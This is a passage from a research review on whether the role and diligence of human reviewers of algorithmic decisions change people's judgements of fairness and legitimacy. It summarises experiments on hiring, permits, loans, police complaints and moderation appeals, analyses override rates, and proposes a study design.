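Henning and Langenbach's results do help with the missing outcomes. They averaged two seven-point ratings, one for the fairness of the decision and one for how appropriately the authority treated the applicant. When the letter gave no reasons, a signed refusal scored 3.22 and an automated one 2.66, so people still rated the human decision higher when it went against the applicant. This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the loan study, that a human reassures people less when the answer is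 no. It isn't decisive, because Meyer apparently made the decision himself, whereas the bank employee only supervised.

Henning and Langenbach also varied the reasons given in the letters. Some letters gave none, some only referred to the applicable regulations, and some set out the general rule. Others added why this applicant had failed or what would have changed the result, for instance that the authority would have granted the asylum seeker's request if his wife or minor child had lived in Hamburg instead of his sister. Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings of both kinds of letter, but they raised automated ones more. The advantage of a human decision shrank to about 0.2 points, from around half a point or more with the other letters. An automated refusal with an individual reason scored about 3.8, well above a signed refusal with no reason.

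This may be related to the gap between HIGH and LOW. People may want a human partly because they want somebody to consider the particular case, and a specific reason is a sign that a person or an algorithm did so. Neither experiment tests this explanation, and individual reasons may also help just by being informative. With individual reasons, the difference between human and automated decisions was no longer significant for the university and refugee letters, but participants still thought the mother looking for daycare was treated more fairly when a human had turned her down, by 0.26 to 0.36 points.

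## Does it matter whether the human decides, advises or only supervises?

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the official could overrule the algorithm in both the HIGH and LOW conditions, and only her diligence changed. Organisations also give their reviewers different amounts of authority. One recruiter decides whom to hire after reading an algorithm's suggestion, another supervises an algorithm that decides, and a third writes a recommendation that somebody else may ignore. If people value a reviewer for what she can change, they should care a good deal which of these jobs she has.

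### Job seekers choosing between hiring systems

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and three quarters had already been evaluated by AI. The study is still a preprint, but Wang and colleagues published their hypotheses and planned tests before they looked at the data.

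Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair that they would prefer as an applicant. The systems differed in six features. Decision authority was "AI decides alone", "AI screens applicants first, human decides" or "AI suggests, human decides". The error rate, meaning the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects, was 10%, 20% or 30%. The other four features were each present or absent.

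| Feature | Compared with | Change in how often people chose the system (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | AI decides alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first, human decides | AI decides alone | +25.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections | 30% | +28.5 |
| Appeal (a human looks again after a rejection) | No appeal | +15.6 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | No option | +12.9 |
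| Meaningful explanation | No explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | No audit | +6.8 |

People chose systems with AI suggestions 60.4% of the time and systems with AI screening 57.5% of the time, but chose systems where AI decides alone only 32% of the time. Putting a human in charge of the decision made people more likely to choose a system, by about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds.

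### A human who never sees the rejected applications

With "AI suggests, human decides" as full review and "AI decides alone" as no human review, the retained share for screening is

0.257 / 0.287 ≈ 0.90

The two human versions differ significantly (p < .001). Judging from that significance level, the share is probably between 83% and 96%.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the software rejects 150 and a recruiter chooses from the remaining 50. If a qualified applicant is among the 150, the recruiter never learns that she applied. If the software only makes suggestions, the recruiter can look at all 200 applications and might still choose her. Screening therefore reduces what the first section called the reviewer's coverage, and the cases it removes are those where the software may have wrongly rejected someone. Surprisingly, the difference between screening and suggesting moved choices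 by only 3 points, about as much as lowering the rate of wrongful rejections by two percentage points.

Applicants did not mind screening more when the software made more mistakes. Their preference for suggestions over screening changed by only 0.5 points between an error rate of 10% and one of 30% (95% interval −2.6 to 3.6). They should have minded screening more at the higher rate if they had noticed that a recruiter can reverse a wrong rejection only when she sees the application. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but it suggests that applicants were not thinking through who reads which applications.

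A simpler explanation is that both versions contain the words "human decides". Respondents read only a few words on a screen, and the text didn't mention that the human never sees the rejected applications. Some may have assumed that they would pass the screening and so meet the human. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, people read an explicit sentence about how seldom the official does her own analysis, and the retained share was 36%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from choices and the other from fairness ratings, and the reviews are weak in different ways. Still, part of the 90% probably arose because respondents weren't told how limited the human's role was.

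Wang and colleagues link the 3-point preference to an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2023) on whether the AI or the human should act first. By their account, people judge a procedure as less just when an AI has more power over the decision than they think its ability warrants. If so, applicants should object more strongly to screening by a bad system. The flat 3-point gap is some evidence against this, at least if people judge an AI's ability by its error rate.

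### Do applicants want the human to catch mistakes?

Wang and colleagues set out to separate two reasons why applicants may want a human, an appeal or an audit. Applicants may value these because they correct errors, or partly for their own sake, for instance because being able to appeal shows that the employer takes applicants seriously. Only the first reason implies that applicants should value an appeal more when the system often rejects the wrong people.

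The clearest evidence comes from appeals, which people valued almost equally whether a system's error rate was 10% or 30%. At a 10% error rate, offering an appeal made people 15 points more likely to choose a system, and at 30% this effect was only 0.1 points larger. If the effect depended only on how many people appeals rescue, it would have tripled to 45 points. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, a system with a 10% error rate wrongly rejects 100 and one with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects 300, so appeals rescue three times as many people under the worse system if the same fraction succeeds.

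Wang and colleagues used equivalence tests, which the comparison of LOW and HUMAN lacked, to find out whether such changes were small enough to ignore. Before seeing the data, they declared that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval for each change fell inside that range.

| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (points) | 90% interval | Inside ±5 points? |
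|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Human option from the start | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Human decides | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

Appeal and the human option would have passed the test even with a limit of 3 points. Human decision-making failed it, but not in the way error correction predicts, which is that a human's advantage over AI alone grows with the error rate. The advantage was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop is no longer significant in a logit model (p = .21), which measures effects on the odds of choosing a system instead of on percentage points, so Wang and colleagues rightly don't conclude that people value the human less when the system makes more errors. It is safer to conclude only that the human's value did not grow with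 the number of errors.

The stated error rate is also ambiguous. Applicants may have read "wrongly rejects about 20% of qualified applicants" as describing the whole system, including the human. In that case, a system with a human was no more accurate than one without, and they preferred it for some other reason. If they instead read it as describing only the AI, they could have hoped that the human would fix some of its mistakes, but then they should have valued the human more when the error rate was 30% than when it was 10%.

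Neither reading supports the simplest version of the error-correction account, but more complicated versions remain possible. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt that appeals work when errors are common, or may suspect that an employer who offers appeals has a better system than the displayed error rate suggests. Either belief could cancel out the extra value of a remedy.

The format may also have hidden any link between people's views on appeals and the error rate. The error rate had a large effect on respondents' choices, and 92% correctly reported afterwards that it had varied. But someone comparing two columns of features may count the good points on each side without considering how they work together. A person who wants appeals only to correct mistakes could still treat "appeal available" as one more good point, whatever the error rate. An experiment in which people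 had already been wrongly rejected would give them more reason to consider the two together.

There is no sign that people regard an appeal as a substitute for a human decision-maker. If they did, an appeal should matter less when a human already makes the decision. Its effect was instead 2.5 points larger in that case, although this difference also disappears in the logit model.

All of these results measure people's choices. In a separate question about legitimacy, Wang and colleagues asked whether an employer using AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. The average answer was 2.85 out of 5, a little below the midpoint. Because the question was about AI hiring in general, it can't show whether a human decision-maker makes a particular system more legitimate. How strongly people favoured a human in their choices was only weakly related to their answers on legitimacy (a correlation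 of at most 0.14), though eight choices per person give a noisy measure of individual preferences.

No one in the experiment knowingly chose a reviewer who was only nominal. A human decided in both human versions, and applicants never learned how often she followed the AI. The 90% is the share retained when a human has full authority over only some of the applications, which is a different weakness from having authority and never using it.

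### A human share from 0% to 75%

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, varied the degree of human involvement. In December 2019 they surveyed 2,143 people in the UK, who chose between systems for processing permit applications. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits based on where people live, which leaves local officials little discretion, and the other half considered permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which leaves them a lot.

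An administrator processed the application in every system, but the human share of the decision was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, and the algorithm made the rest. The table shows the change in how often people chose a system, in percentage points, compared with a human share of 0%.

| Human share of the decision | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
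| 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

For visas, support rises very slightly with the human share, as it would if people responded to the degree of human involvement, but only the 4-point gain at 75% is clearly different from zero. Horvath and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred to cap human involvement at 25% for the parking permits with much discretion. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on one estimate that passes only a lenient test of significance (p < .1). Fairness ratings, on a seven-point scale, hardly changed with the human share in any of the three settings.

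Respondents did react to other features. An algorithm that was right 99% of the time instead of 80% gained 11 to 18 points, and a system without appeals lost 9 to 12. Horvath and colleagues also expected a larger human share to make people more tolerant of inaccurate systems, but found little evidence of this. Their finding agrees with the American result, which came six and a half years earlier and concerned a different kind of decision.

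A human mattered much more to the American job seekers. To explore why, we can roughly compare the studies by measuring the effect of the human's role against the effect of errors, because several studies varied both the role and the error rate.

| Study | Outcome | Change in the human's role | Cut in errors with about the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldman and Martin | Legitimacy | A professional oversees the program, compared with notice alone | 10 percentage points |
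| Wang and colleagues | Choice | A human decides instead of AI alone | 19 percentage points |
| Horvath and colleagues, visas | Choice | An administrator makes 75% of the decision instead of 0% | 4 percentage points |

These conversions are crude, because the studies define errors differently and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the effects in their experiment as rates at which people would trade one feature for another. But rounding can't explain the gap between 4 and 19.

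The studies' different baselines may explain much of the difference in their results. The job seekers compared a human with "AI decides alone", whereas the British respondents always had an administrator, even when the algorithm made the entire decision. An administrator who handles the paperwork but has no part in the decision is close to a nominal reviewer. If a human presence is enough to satisfy people, all of Horvath and colleagues' respondents already had it, and giving the administrator a larger share of the decision could add little.

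The results would look the same if people didn't mind how a council issues parking permits. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a version without an administrator. The wording may also have weakened the effect. An official can't literally make 75% of a decision to grant a visa, so respondents could have pictured one who decides three cases out of four, or one whose opinion counts for three quarters of a score. British citizens don't apply for British visas, so for that task they were judging a procedure for other people.

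Some respondents cared about the human share. Among people who prefer to deal with officials in person or by phone, support for a visa system rose from 47% with no human share to 54% with a human share of 75%. Horvath and colleagues found no such pattern among people who would rather use an app, so the small average gain may come mostly from those who prefer dealing with officials.

### Deciding compared with supervising

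In the loan study where oversight made no difference, a bank employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure. The human had a larger role in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the later study that Mireia Yurrita's thesis draws on. The researchers asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In the automated version, the owner of a reported property got a warning letter if an AI system classified the rental as illegal. In the other version, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and used her own judgement to decide whether to send the warning.

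People rated the process with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also rated its decision-maker as more able, more benevolent and more principled. Benevolence ratings were still below the midpoint on a scale from −3 to +3, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without her, perhaps because she could still decide to send them a warning.

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human helped in the holiday-rental study because she made the decision instead of monitoring the AI. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between their results and the loan study. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing separate experiments. The holiday-rental study randomly assigned people to a civil servant who decides or to no civil servant, so it did not test one who only supervises. It also differs from the loan study in that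 a city decides instead of a bank, and in how fairness was measured. Its participants also rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they rated fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the civil servant.

Earlier work doesn't settle whether the human's role matters. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Nagtegaal (2021) found that combining a human with an algorithm could make people see simple decisions as procedurally fairer. For complex decisions, people preferred the combination only when they compared it side by side with another arrangement, not when separate groups each judged one. Yurrita and colleagues say the human in that study evaluated the algorithm's output, which sounds like deciding, but they also list the study among those in which humans mainly supervised. Until the human's role is clear, Nagtegaal's result can't count as evidence for the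 value of either deciding or supervising.

The holiday-rental study also complicates the case against error correction. Once the researchers accounted for how able people thought the decision-maker was, the civil servant's presence made no further detectable difference to perceived fairness. The same was true when they accounted for integrity instead. People who think involving a human makes the decision-maker more able may well expect fewer mistakes. But ability in this study also covered adapting to changing conditions, and the ability ratings, like Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's accuracy ratings, may partly reflect how fair people already found the process.

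The civil servant's position is nearly the reverse of the recruiter's under AI screening. She reviews the case of every owner the AI would accuse, so no one gets a warning without a human decision. The recruiter sees only the applicants the AI has let through. Both arrangements fit the description "AI first, human decides", but only the civil servant reviews the cases of people the AI has wronged. No experiment has compared the two to see whether people care which of the AI's errors the human can correct.

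### What people say they want

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked people directly which arrangement they thought best. They surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023, and weighted both samples to resemble the adult population. Respondents considered seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants for interview, stopping a medical therapy and releasing prisoners.

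They could choose from four arrangements. In an "AI decision with human oversight", the AI makes the decision, but a human always checks it and intervenes if necessary. In a "human decision with AI assistance", the human decides and the AI advises. The table shows the average shares across the seven decisions, leaving out the few who did not know.

| Best arrangement | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
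| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decision with human oversight | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human decision with AI assistance | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |

In both years, more people wanted the human to decide with the AI's help than wanted the human to check the AI's decisions, by 12 points in 2022 and 15 in 2023. The oversight option described a human who always checks, which is far more than the bank employee did in the loan study and probably more than many real supervisors do. People who still preferred a human decision-maker seem to have cared about who decides, not only about whether a human looks at each case.

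Support for oversight fell significantly between the surveys, by 3.9 points, while the 1.5-point decline for AI assistance was within the range of chance. This doesn't necessarily mean that people lost faith in human supervisors but kept their faith in assisted human decisions, because the two declines are close in size and Baumann and colleagues don't test whether they differ from each other. The totals also don't show how individual preferences changed. Some people may have moved from oversight to AI assistance while others moved from AI assistance to humans only, which would leave support for AI assistance almost unchanged.

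The share who wanted a human to make the decision, with or without AI, rose more clearly, from 60% to 66%. Baumann and colleagues associate this change with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, but comparing two dates cannot rule out other causes. The second survey is also now three years old.

People can prefer one arrangement and still find the others legitimate, so the survey can't show how much legitimacy an office would lose by making the human a supervisor.

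### The human who only advises

Every human in the studies above makes the decision, makes part of it, or is there to check on a machine. Experiments rarely include a human who can only give an opinion, like the officers in office D of the opening example.

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, come closest to testing this question. They had 428 people play drone operators in a computer simulation. Some had to send gas masks to one of several groups of people near a chemical leak. Others had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone heading for a football stadium, knowing that the wreckage might kill people on the ground. Each participant worked with a human expert on one mission and an AI expert on another. For some participants the expert only gave advice, and for the rest the expert made a choice that the participant could veto. Participants had 30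 seconds for each decision.

The expert's role made no significant difference to trust in either the human (p = .533) or the AI (p = .136). It also did not significantly change how often participants went along with the expert, though that result was close to the usual threshold (p = .068), so a real effect remains possible. Regardless of role, participants rated the human as more morally trustworthy (5.00 against 4.46) and the AI as more capable (5.66 against 5.15).

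This result may not show that people affected by a decision trust a human adviser as much as a human decider, because the participants were operators and so took the official's position. They kept the final say in both versions, and the researchers told them that they were responsible for the outcome either way. A veto and a free choice are not very different for someone with that much control. A benefit claimant has no veto, and whether an officer can grant her claim or only recommend it may determine whether she can pay the rent.

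The human expert also advised a person, not an algorithm. None of these studies told decision subjects that a human gives an opinion and the algorithm then makes the decision. The 25% level in the British permit study might be similar if respondents took it to mean that the algorithm gives some weight to the administrator's view, but they may have understood it differently. Advisory citizen panels, whose members recommend but don't decide, are a closer comparison, though the research on them isn't about algorithms.

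### A step or a slope?

In the American hiring data, support seems to rise in a step rather than steadily as the human gains power. With "AI decides alone" set at 0 and "AI suggests, human decides" at 28.7, the middle version, screening, stands at 25.7. It would be at about 14 if support rose evenly with the human's formal authority. Wang and colleagues also found that placing the three versions on a straight line described the choices no better than treating them as separate categories.

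We can't conclude much from where the middle version falls, because nobody knows how much power screening should count as. Someone who thinks that hiring is almost entirely the final choice among the best candidates would expect it to come close to the top. The British data help a little because they put numbers on the human share. They show no sudden jump between 0% and 75%, only a shallow slope for visas and an uneven line for parking. That would fit a jump below the lowest level, between no human at all and an administrator who handles the application. Horvath and colleagues didn't test for one there, so the idea rests on comparing their results with the American ones.

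Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results are evidence that perceived fairness depends on more than whether a human has the final say. In their LOW condition, the official kept the final say, but her contribution to perceived fairness fell by almost two thirds.

Most likely, when people read a description of a reviewer's formal authority, what matters to them is mainly whether a human decides, but when they learn how she uses that authority, they rate her gradually lower the less careful she is. An experiment could test this by giving the reviewer one of three roles (deciding, supervising or advising) and independently varying how often she is said to examine a case. If people prefer a human decider because they imagine a conscientious one, the gap between the roles should shrink when every reviewer examines only one case in a hundred. If they care about the authority itself, they should still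 rate a negligent decider above a negligent adviser.

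## What does an override rate tell people, and does disclosing it change their judgement?

An outsider can seldom see how carefully an officer examines a file. Whether she changed the result is easier to record, because a computer system can log both the software's output and the final decision. The override rate is therefore one of the simpler figures for an organisation to publish about its reviewers, but it is hard to interpret.

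Suppose the software at one housing office gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the officer corrects every mistake. Her override rate is 2%, and no wrong decisions remain. At a second office, the software gets 200 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the officer corrects only 20 of them. Her override rate is also 2%, but 180 claimants, or 18%, still get the wrong decision. A claimant whom the software wrongly refuses is certain to have the decision corrected at the first office but has only a 10% chance at the second.

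Both examples assume that officers never overturn a correct output. If that holds, the share of wrong decisions left after review is the software's error rate minus the override rate. In practice officers can also overturn correct outputs, as in the last two rows of this table.

| Software's errors per 1,000 claims | Errors the officer corrects | Correct outputs she overturns | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
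|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

For decisions with only two possible results, such as grant or refuse, the general rule is

error rate after review = software's error rate + override rate × (1 − 2 × share of overrides that are right)

Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the third row exactly half are right, so the number of errors stays the same, though some now affect different people. In the fourth row the officer doubles the number of errors.

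A higher override rate isn't necessarily better either. If software errs in 20% of cases and an officer rightly overrides it in 15%, she overrides far more often than the officer in the first row, but 5% of her claimants still get the wrong decision.

An override rate also depends on its denominator. If the software refuses 300 of 1,000 claims and the officer reverses 20 of those refusals, the office can truthfully report an override rate of 2% of claims or 6.7% of refusals. The second figure is more useful to someone whose claim has been refused.

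An overall rate can also hide unequal treatment. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, 904 citizens were more likely to follow advice about a case when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Suppose an officer with that tendency handles 500 claims from each of two groups, and the software wrongly refuses 20 people in each. She might correct all 20 mistakes in one group and none in the other, and her override rate would be 2%, the same as if she had corrected 10 in each.

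The same pattern did not appear among 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that relied on nationality to make predictions about childcare benefit claimants. None of the three experiments showed people deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert. A low override rate may therefore reflect a general habit of following advice, whether it comes from an algorithm or a colleague.

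### First decisions and appeals

The content of overrides matters more than their number, because frequent overrides can either harm or help the people affected. According to Green, US judges who often overrode release recommendations raised detention rates, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, an evaluation found that staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

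These judges and screeners act on an algorithm's output before anybody complains, so their override rate would be a share of all the cases they review. An appeal rate covers only the cases that people contest, and the two rates can differ widely even at the same organisation.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets social media users challenge a moderation decision, such as the removal of a post, through the platform's own complaints process. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their original decision, fully or partly, in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%.

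The 39% is the share of contested moderation decisions that were reversed. It isn't an error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to complain when they have a good case. The share of all decisions reversed depends on how many are contested. If users contested one in a hundred (an invented figure), about 0.4% of all decisions would be reversed. The companies report these numbers themselves. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total, so the average is weak evidence about any smaller platform.

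Complaints against the police show how much a success rate depends on who complains. In an unfinished draft, *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) followed civilian allegations in three American cities from 2015 to 2020. No algorithm was involved, and a complaint about an officer's behaviour isn't quite an appeal against a decision, but both depend on a reviewer with the power to say that an official was wrong.

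| City | Allegations | Share that investigators upheld |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46,717 | 9.9% |
| Chicago | 62,067 | 11.6% |
| Philadelphia | 10,953 | 13.5% |

Philadelphia has a separate channel that mostly handles complaints from police staff and their relatives. In a sample of those cases, investigators upheld 57.6%, compared with 16.2% of complaints from the public. Police staff may bring stronger evidence, or investigators may take them more seriously, but the percentages don't show which. The rate also varied by type of allegation. Philadelphia's investigators upheld 29.3% of allegations that the department had classed as departmental violations, but not one civil rights allegation in the whole period. Ba and colleagues consider it very unlikely that all of the civil rights complaints were baseless.

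Winning a complaint doesn't always lead to a penalty. In New York, a third of upheld allegations have no record of discipline, and another 57% ended in a warning or training. A published success rate of 9.9% would make the process look more powerful than it was.

Philadelphia also provides a real case of overrides that may have made decisions worse. After investigators uphold an allegation, the department can bring charges before a three-member board. The board found officers not guilty on about a quarter of the charged allegations. Ba and colleagues read the files and judged that in over half of the acquittals for lack of evidence, members had not applied the board's own standard consistently. That standard required only that misconduct be more likely than not, yet one member cleared an officer because of "reasonable doubt". Someone who knew only that the board often disagreed with the investigators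 might have thought it was checking their work vigorously.

### What happens when people see performance figures?

No published experiment appears to have given people a human reviewer's override rate and then measured perceived legitimacy, fairness or trust. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not give one for their LOW version, nor did Wang and colleagues for their hiring systems. The nearest evidence comes from studies that disclosed other figures about decision-makers.

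Bansak and Paulson (2024) carried out the largest of these, *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. In mid-2022 they surveyed 9,030 American adults, recruited to match the population on age, gender, income and several other characteristics. About half considered who should decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail, and the rest considered who should approve bank loans. Each person saw ten pairs of decision-makers, chose one from each pair and rated the performance of both from 1 to 7. Some groups saw pairs of humans, some saw pairs of algorithms, and others saw a human paired with an algorithm.

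Every decision-maker came with three randomly chosen figures. For the jail decisions, the first was the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release. The other two were false positive rates, the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. The loan version used defaults and wrongly denied loans instead.

People used the figures when choosing a decision-maker. A crime rate 10 percentage points higher lowered the chance that people chose a decision-maker by about 11 points. The same increase in the false positive rate lowered it by about 8 points if the rate was for minority defendants and 6 if it was for white defendants. When choosing between a human and an algorithm, people still chose the human more often, by 7.6 points for jail decisions and 4.3 for loans, although the figures for both came from the same ranges. Bansak and Paulson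 estimate that a majority would choose the algorithm if its crime rate were at least 8 points below that of an otherwise identical judge.

This suggests that people would take notice if an office disclosed how many wrong decisions remain after review. They might not respond to an override rate, which doesn't measure performance unless one also knows how often the algorithm and the reviewer are right. Respondents would have to combine several figures, and Bansak and Paulson have some relevant evidence on that.

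Survey respondents were told that a gap between the two false positive rates raised concerns about racial discrimination, but they had to work out the gap from the table. The gap had little influence on them, and closing one of 20 points mattered about as much as cutting both false positive rates by 3 points. Difficulty with the subtraction may not be the reason, since the gap mattered about as little to people with a college degree, and to those who took longer over the survey, as to everybody else. Still, the subtraction was easier than the calculation needed to judge an override rate, and nobody knows how much more the gap would have mattered if the table had shown it.

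People's stated priorities might not match their choices. When Bansak and Paulson asked about priorities, 26% of respondents in the jail scenario put equal false positive rates first and 20% put low false positive rates first. But low rates affected their choices much more than equal rates did. A survey that asked people directly whether reviewers should override algorithms more often could therefore overstate how much that opinion affects their judgement of a real office.

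Respondents also disagreed about whether humans or algorithms make better decisions. In the jail scenario, 33% thought that real-world algorithms are both fairer and better at keeping crime low, while 40% thought judges are. The first group chose the algorithm 56% of the time and the second chose the human 63% of the time, even though both saw the same kinds of performance figures. The first group could easily take an override rate of 2% as a sign of excellent software, and the second as a sign of a lazy reviewer. If they did, disclosing the rate might raise one group's ratings and lower the other's, with little effect on the average. Bansak and Paulson didn't test this, and they hadn't originally planned to analyse responses by belief.

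Their results also bear on whether people judge human mistakes more severely than algorithmic ones. When respondents compared a human with an algorithm, errors counted about equally against both. When they compared two humans or two algorithms, errors counted slightly less against the algorithms. This second result agrees with Waldman and Martin's finding that errors damaged the legitimacy of human decisions more. A reviewer who wrongly overturns a correct output might therefore lose more public approval than the software would for the same mistake.

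None of the decision-makers in this experiment was a human reviewing an algorithm. Bansak and Paulson deliberately left out such combinations to study attitudes to purely human and purely algorithmic decision-makers, so a retained share cannot be calculated from their results. Their respondents also judged as members of the public, and the outcomes were choice and rated performance, not legitimacy.

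### When people learn that complaints rarely succeed

Ba and colleagues tested something closer to an override rate by showing residents real complaint statistics for their city's police. The statistics covered the number of complaints, the most common types, the number that investigators upheld, and the number that led to warnings or suspensions. Some respondents rated their trust in various institutions just before and after reading the statistics.

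In New York, where 1,771 people took the survey, average trust in the police fell from 2.86 to 2.72 on a four-point scale, a drop too large to attribute to chance. This is the best available sign that people think less of an institution when they learn how rarely its reviewers side with complainants.

The drop may have had other causes, because everybody in this comparison saw the statistics. Answering the same question twice within a few minutes can change the answer by itself. Trust in the city's courts and in the military also fell, by about 0.05 each, although the statistics had nothing to do with the military. Those two drops were just short of statistical significance, but they suggest that something other than the complaint figures may have caused part of the decline in trust in the police. Respondents also learned about weak discipline and the kinds of misconduct people allege, either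 of which could have lowered trust even if investigators had upheld half of the complaints.

After reading the figures, New Yorkers said they were as likely as before to call the police, and they favoured slightly lighter penalties for abuse of authority. People in Chicago favoured harsher penalties for excessive force. The drop that Ba and colleagues report for Chicago is in trust in the mayor.

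Their draft also reports that detailed accounts of how investigators had handled individual complaints led to more positive assessments than these totals did. Such an account shows readers what an investigator did, even if the complainant lost. The difference would make sense if people care about the work behind a result as well as the chance of changing it. The same figure might harm trust less if it appeared next to a description of careful review.

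An experiment on civilian review boards suggests that visible disagreement may reduce trust, even if a low success rate does too. These boards are panels from outside the police that examine complaints about officers. In August 2024, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, had 2,503 American adults read about an investigation into a police officer. In some versions, only the police chief announced a finding. In others, a review board also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

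Adding a board did not significantly change people's trust, on average, that the investigation was fair, but it did raise that trust among those who strongly disliked the police. When the board agreed with the chief, people trusted him to make fair decisions in future about as much as when he acted alone. When the board disagreed, that trust fell by 0.35 points if he had cleared the officer and by 0.41 if he had found misconduct.

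Disagreement also lowered trust in the board's future decisions. Trust was 0.15 points lower when only the board found misconduct than when both bodies cleared the officer, and 0.38 points lower when only the board cleared the officer than when both found misconduct. Liberals trusted the board more when it found misconduct and the chief disagreed, while moderates and conservatives trusted it less.

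An override is also a disagreement, so publishing many of them could draw attention to the software's mistakes and lower trust in the office that uses it. It could also lower trust in the reviewer among people who preferred the original result. But a single dispute over misconduct is a poor guide to how people react to a rate, because people know that an independent body exists to challenge the police, and they take sides about policing. They may not be alarmed when an officer corrects software a few times in a hundred, and may even expect it.

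Appeals don't always improve people's opinion of a decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment on social media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none made people see the automated decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. But in the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, an appeal clearly raised perceived fairness. This may be because people expect a bank to reconsider and a platform not to. An experiment could test this explanation by telling people the appeal's success rate. If it is right, the gap between the two settings should shrink, because people would no longer have to guess.

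### How a direct test could work

A direct test would independently vary how often the software errs, how often the officer overrides it, and how many of her overrides are right. For a simple version of this test, the table shows how many of 1,000 decisions would be wrong after review.

| Software's errors | Decisions the officer changes | Wrong at the end if all her changes are right | Wrong at the end if half are right |
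|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| 200 | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The experiment would also need two versions without a human reviewer, one with 50 wrong decisions and one with 200, and two in which an officer reviews every claim but changes nothing. That makes twelve groups. Respondents should see plain counts and the final number of wrong decisions, so that the results don't depend on their arithmetic.

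The last column is the most informative because the officer there never changes the total number of errors. If the software makes 50 errors, 50 decisions end up wrong whether there is no officer, an officer who changes nothing, or one who changes 10 or 40 decisions. If people rate all the versions with an officer equally, and above the version without one, they value her presence, however little she does. If their ratings rise with the number of changes, they value a reviewer who acts, even when her changes don't help overall. If the override rate matters only when all of her changes are right, they want her to correct errors.

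All participants should read that the office refused the claim, because perceived legitimacy includes accepting bad outcomes. They should then rate whether the office had the right to decide and whether they would accept the refusal. The time the officer spends on each file would have to be the same in every version. Otherwise, participants who read about few overrides might assume she was rushed and give lower ratings for that reason.

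Another group of respondents should see only a sentence that an office might print, such as "Our officers change 2% of the software's decisions". They could estimate how many errors the software makes and how many the officer catches. Their answers would show whether they take a low rate as a sign that the software is accurate or that the reviewer misses errors.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach needed 400 people per group for a good chance of detecting a fairness gap of 0.27 points. Detecting a gap of 0.20 points, which is what they found between LOW and MACHINE, would take about 730 per group if ratings vary as much (400 × (0.27 / 0.20)²). Twelve groups of that size would need almost 8,800 people, slightly fewer than Bansak and Paulson surveyed. Researchers who care only about the average effect of each number could combine groups and use a smaller sample.

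## Does it matter how long the reviewer spends on a case?

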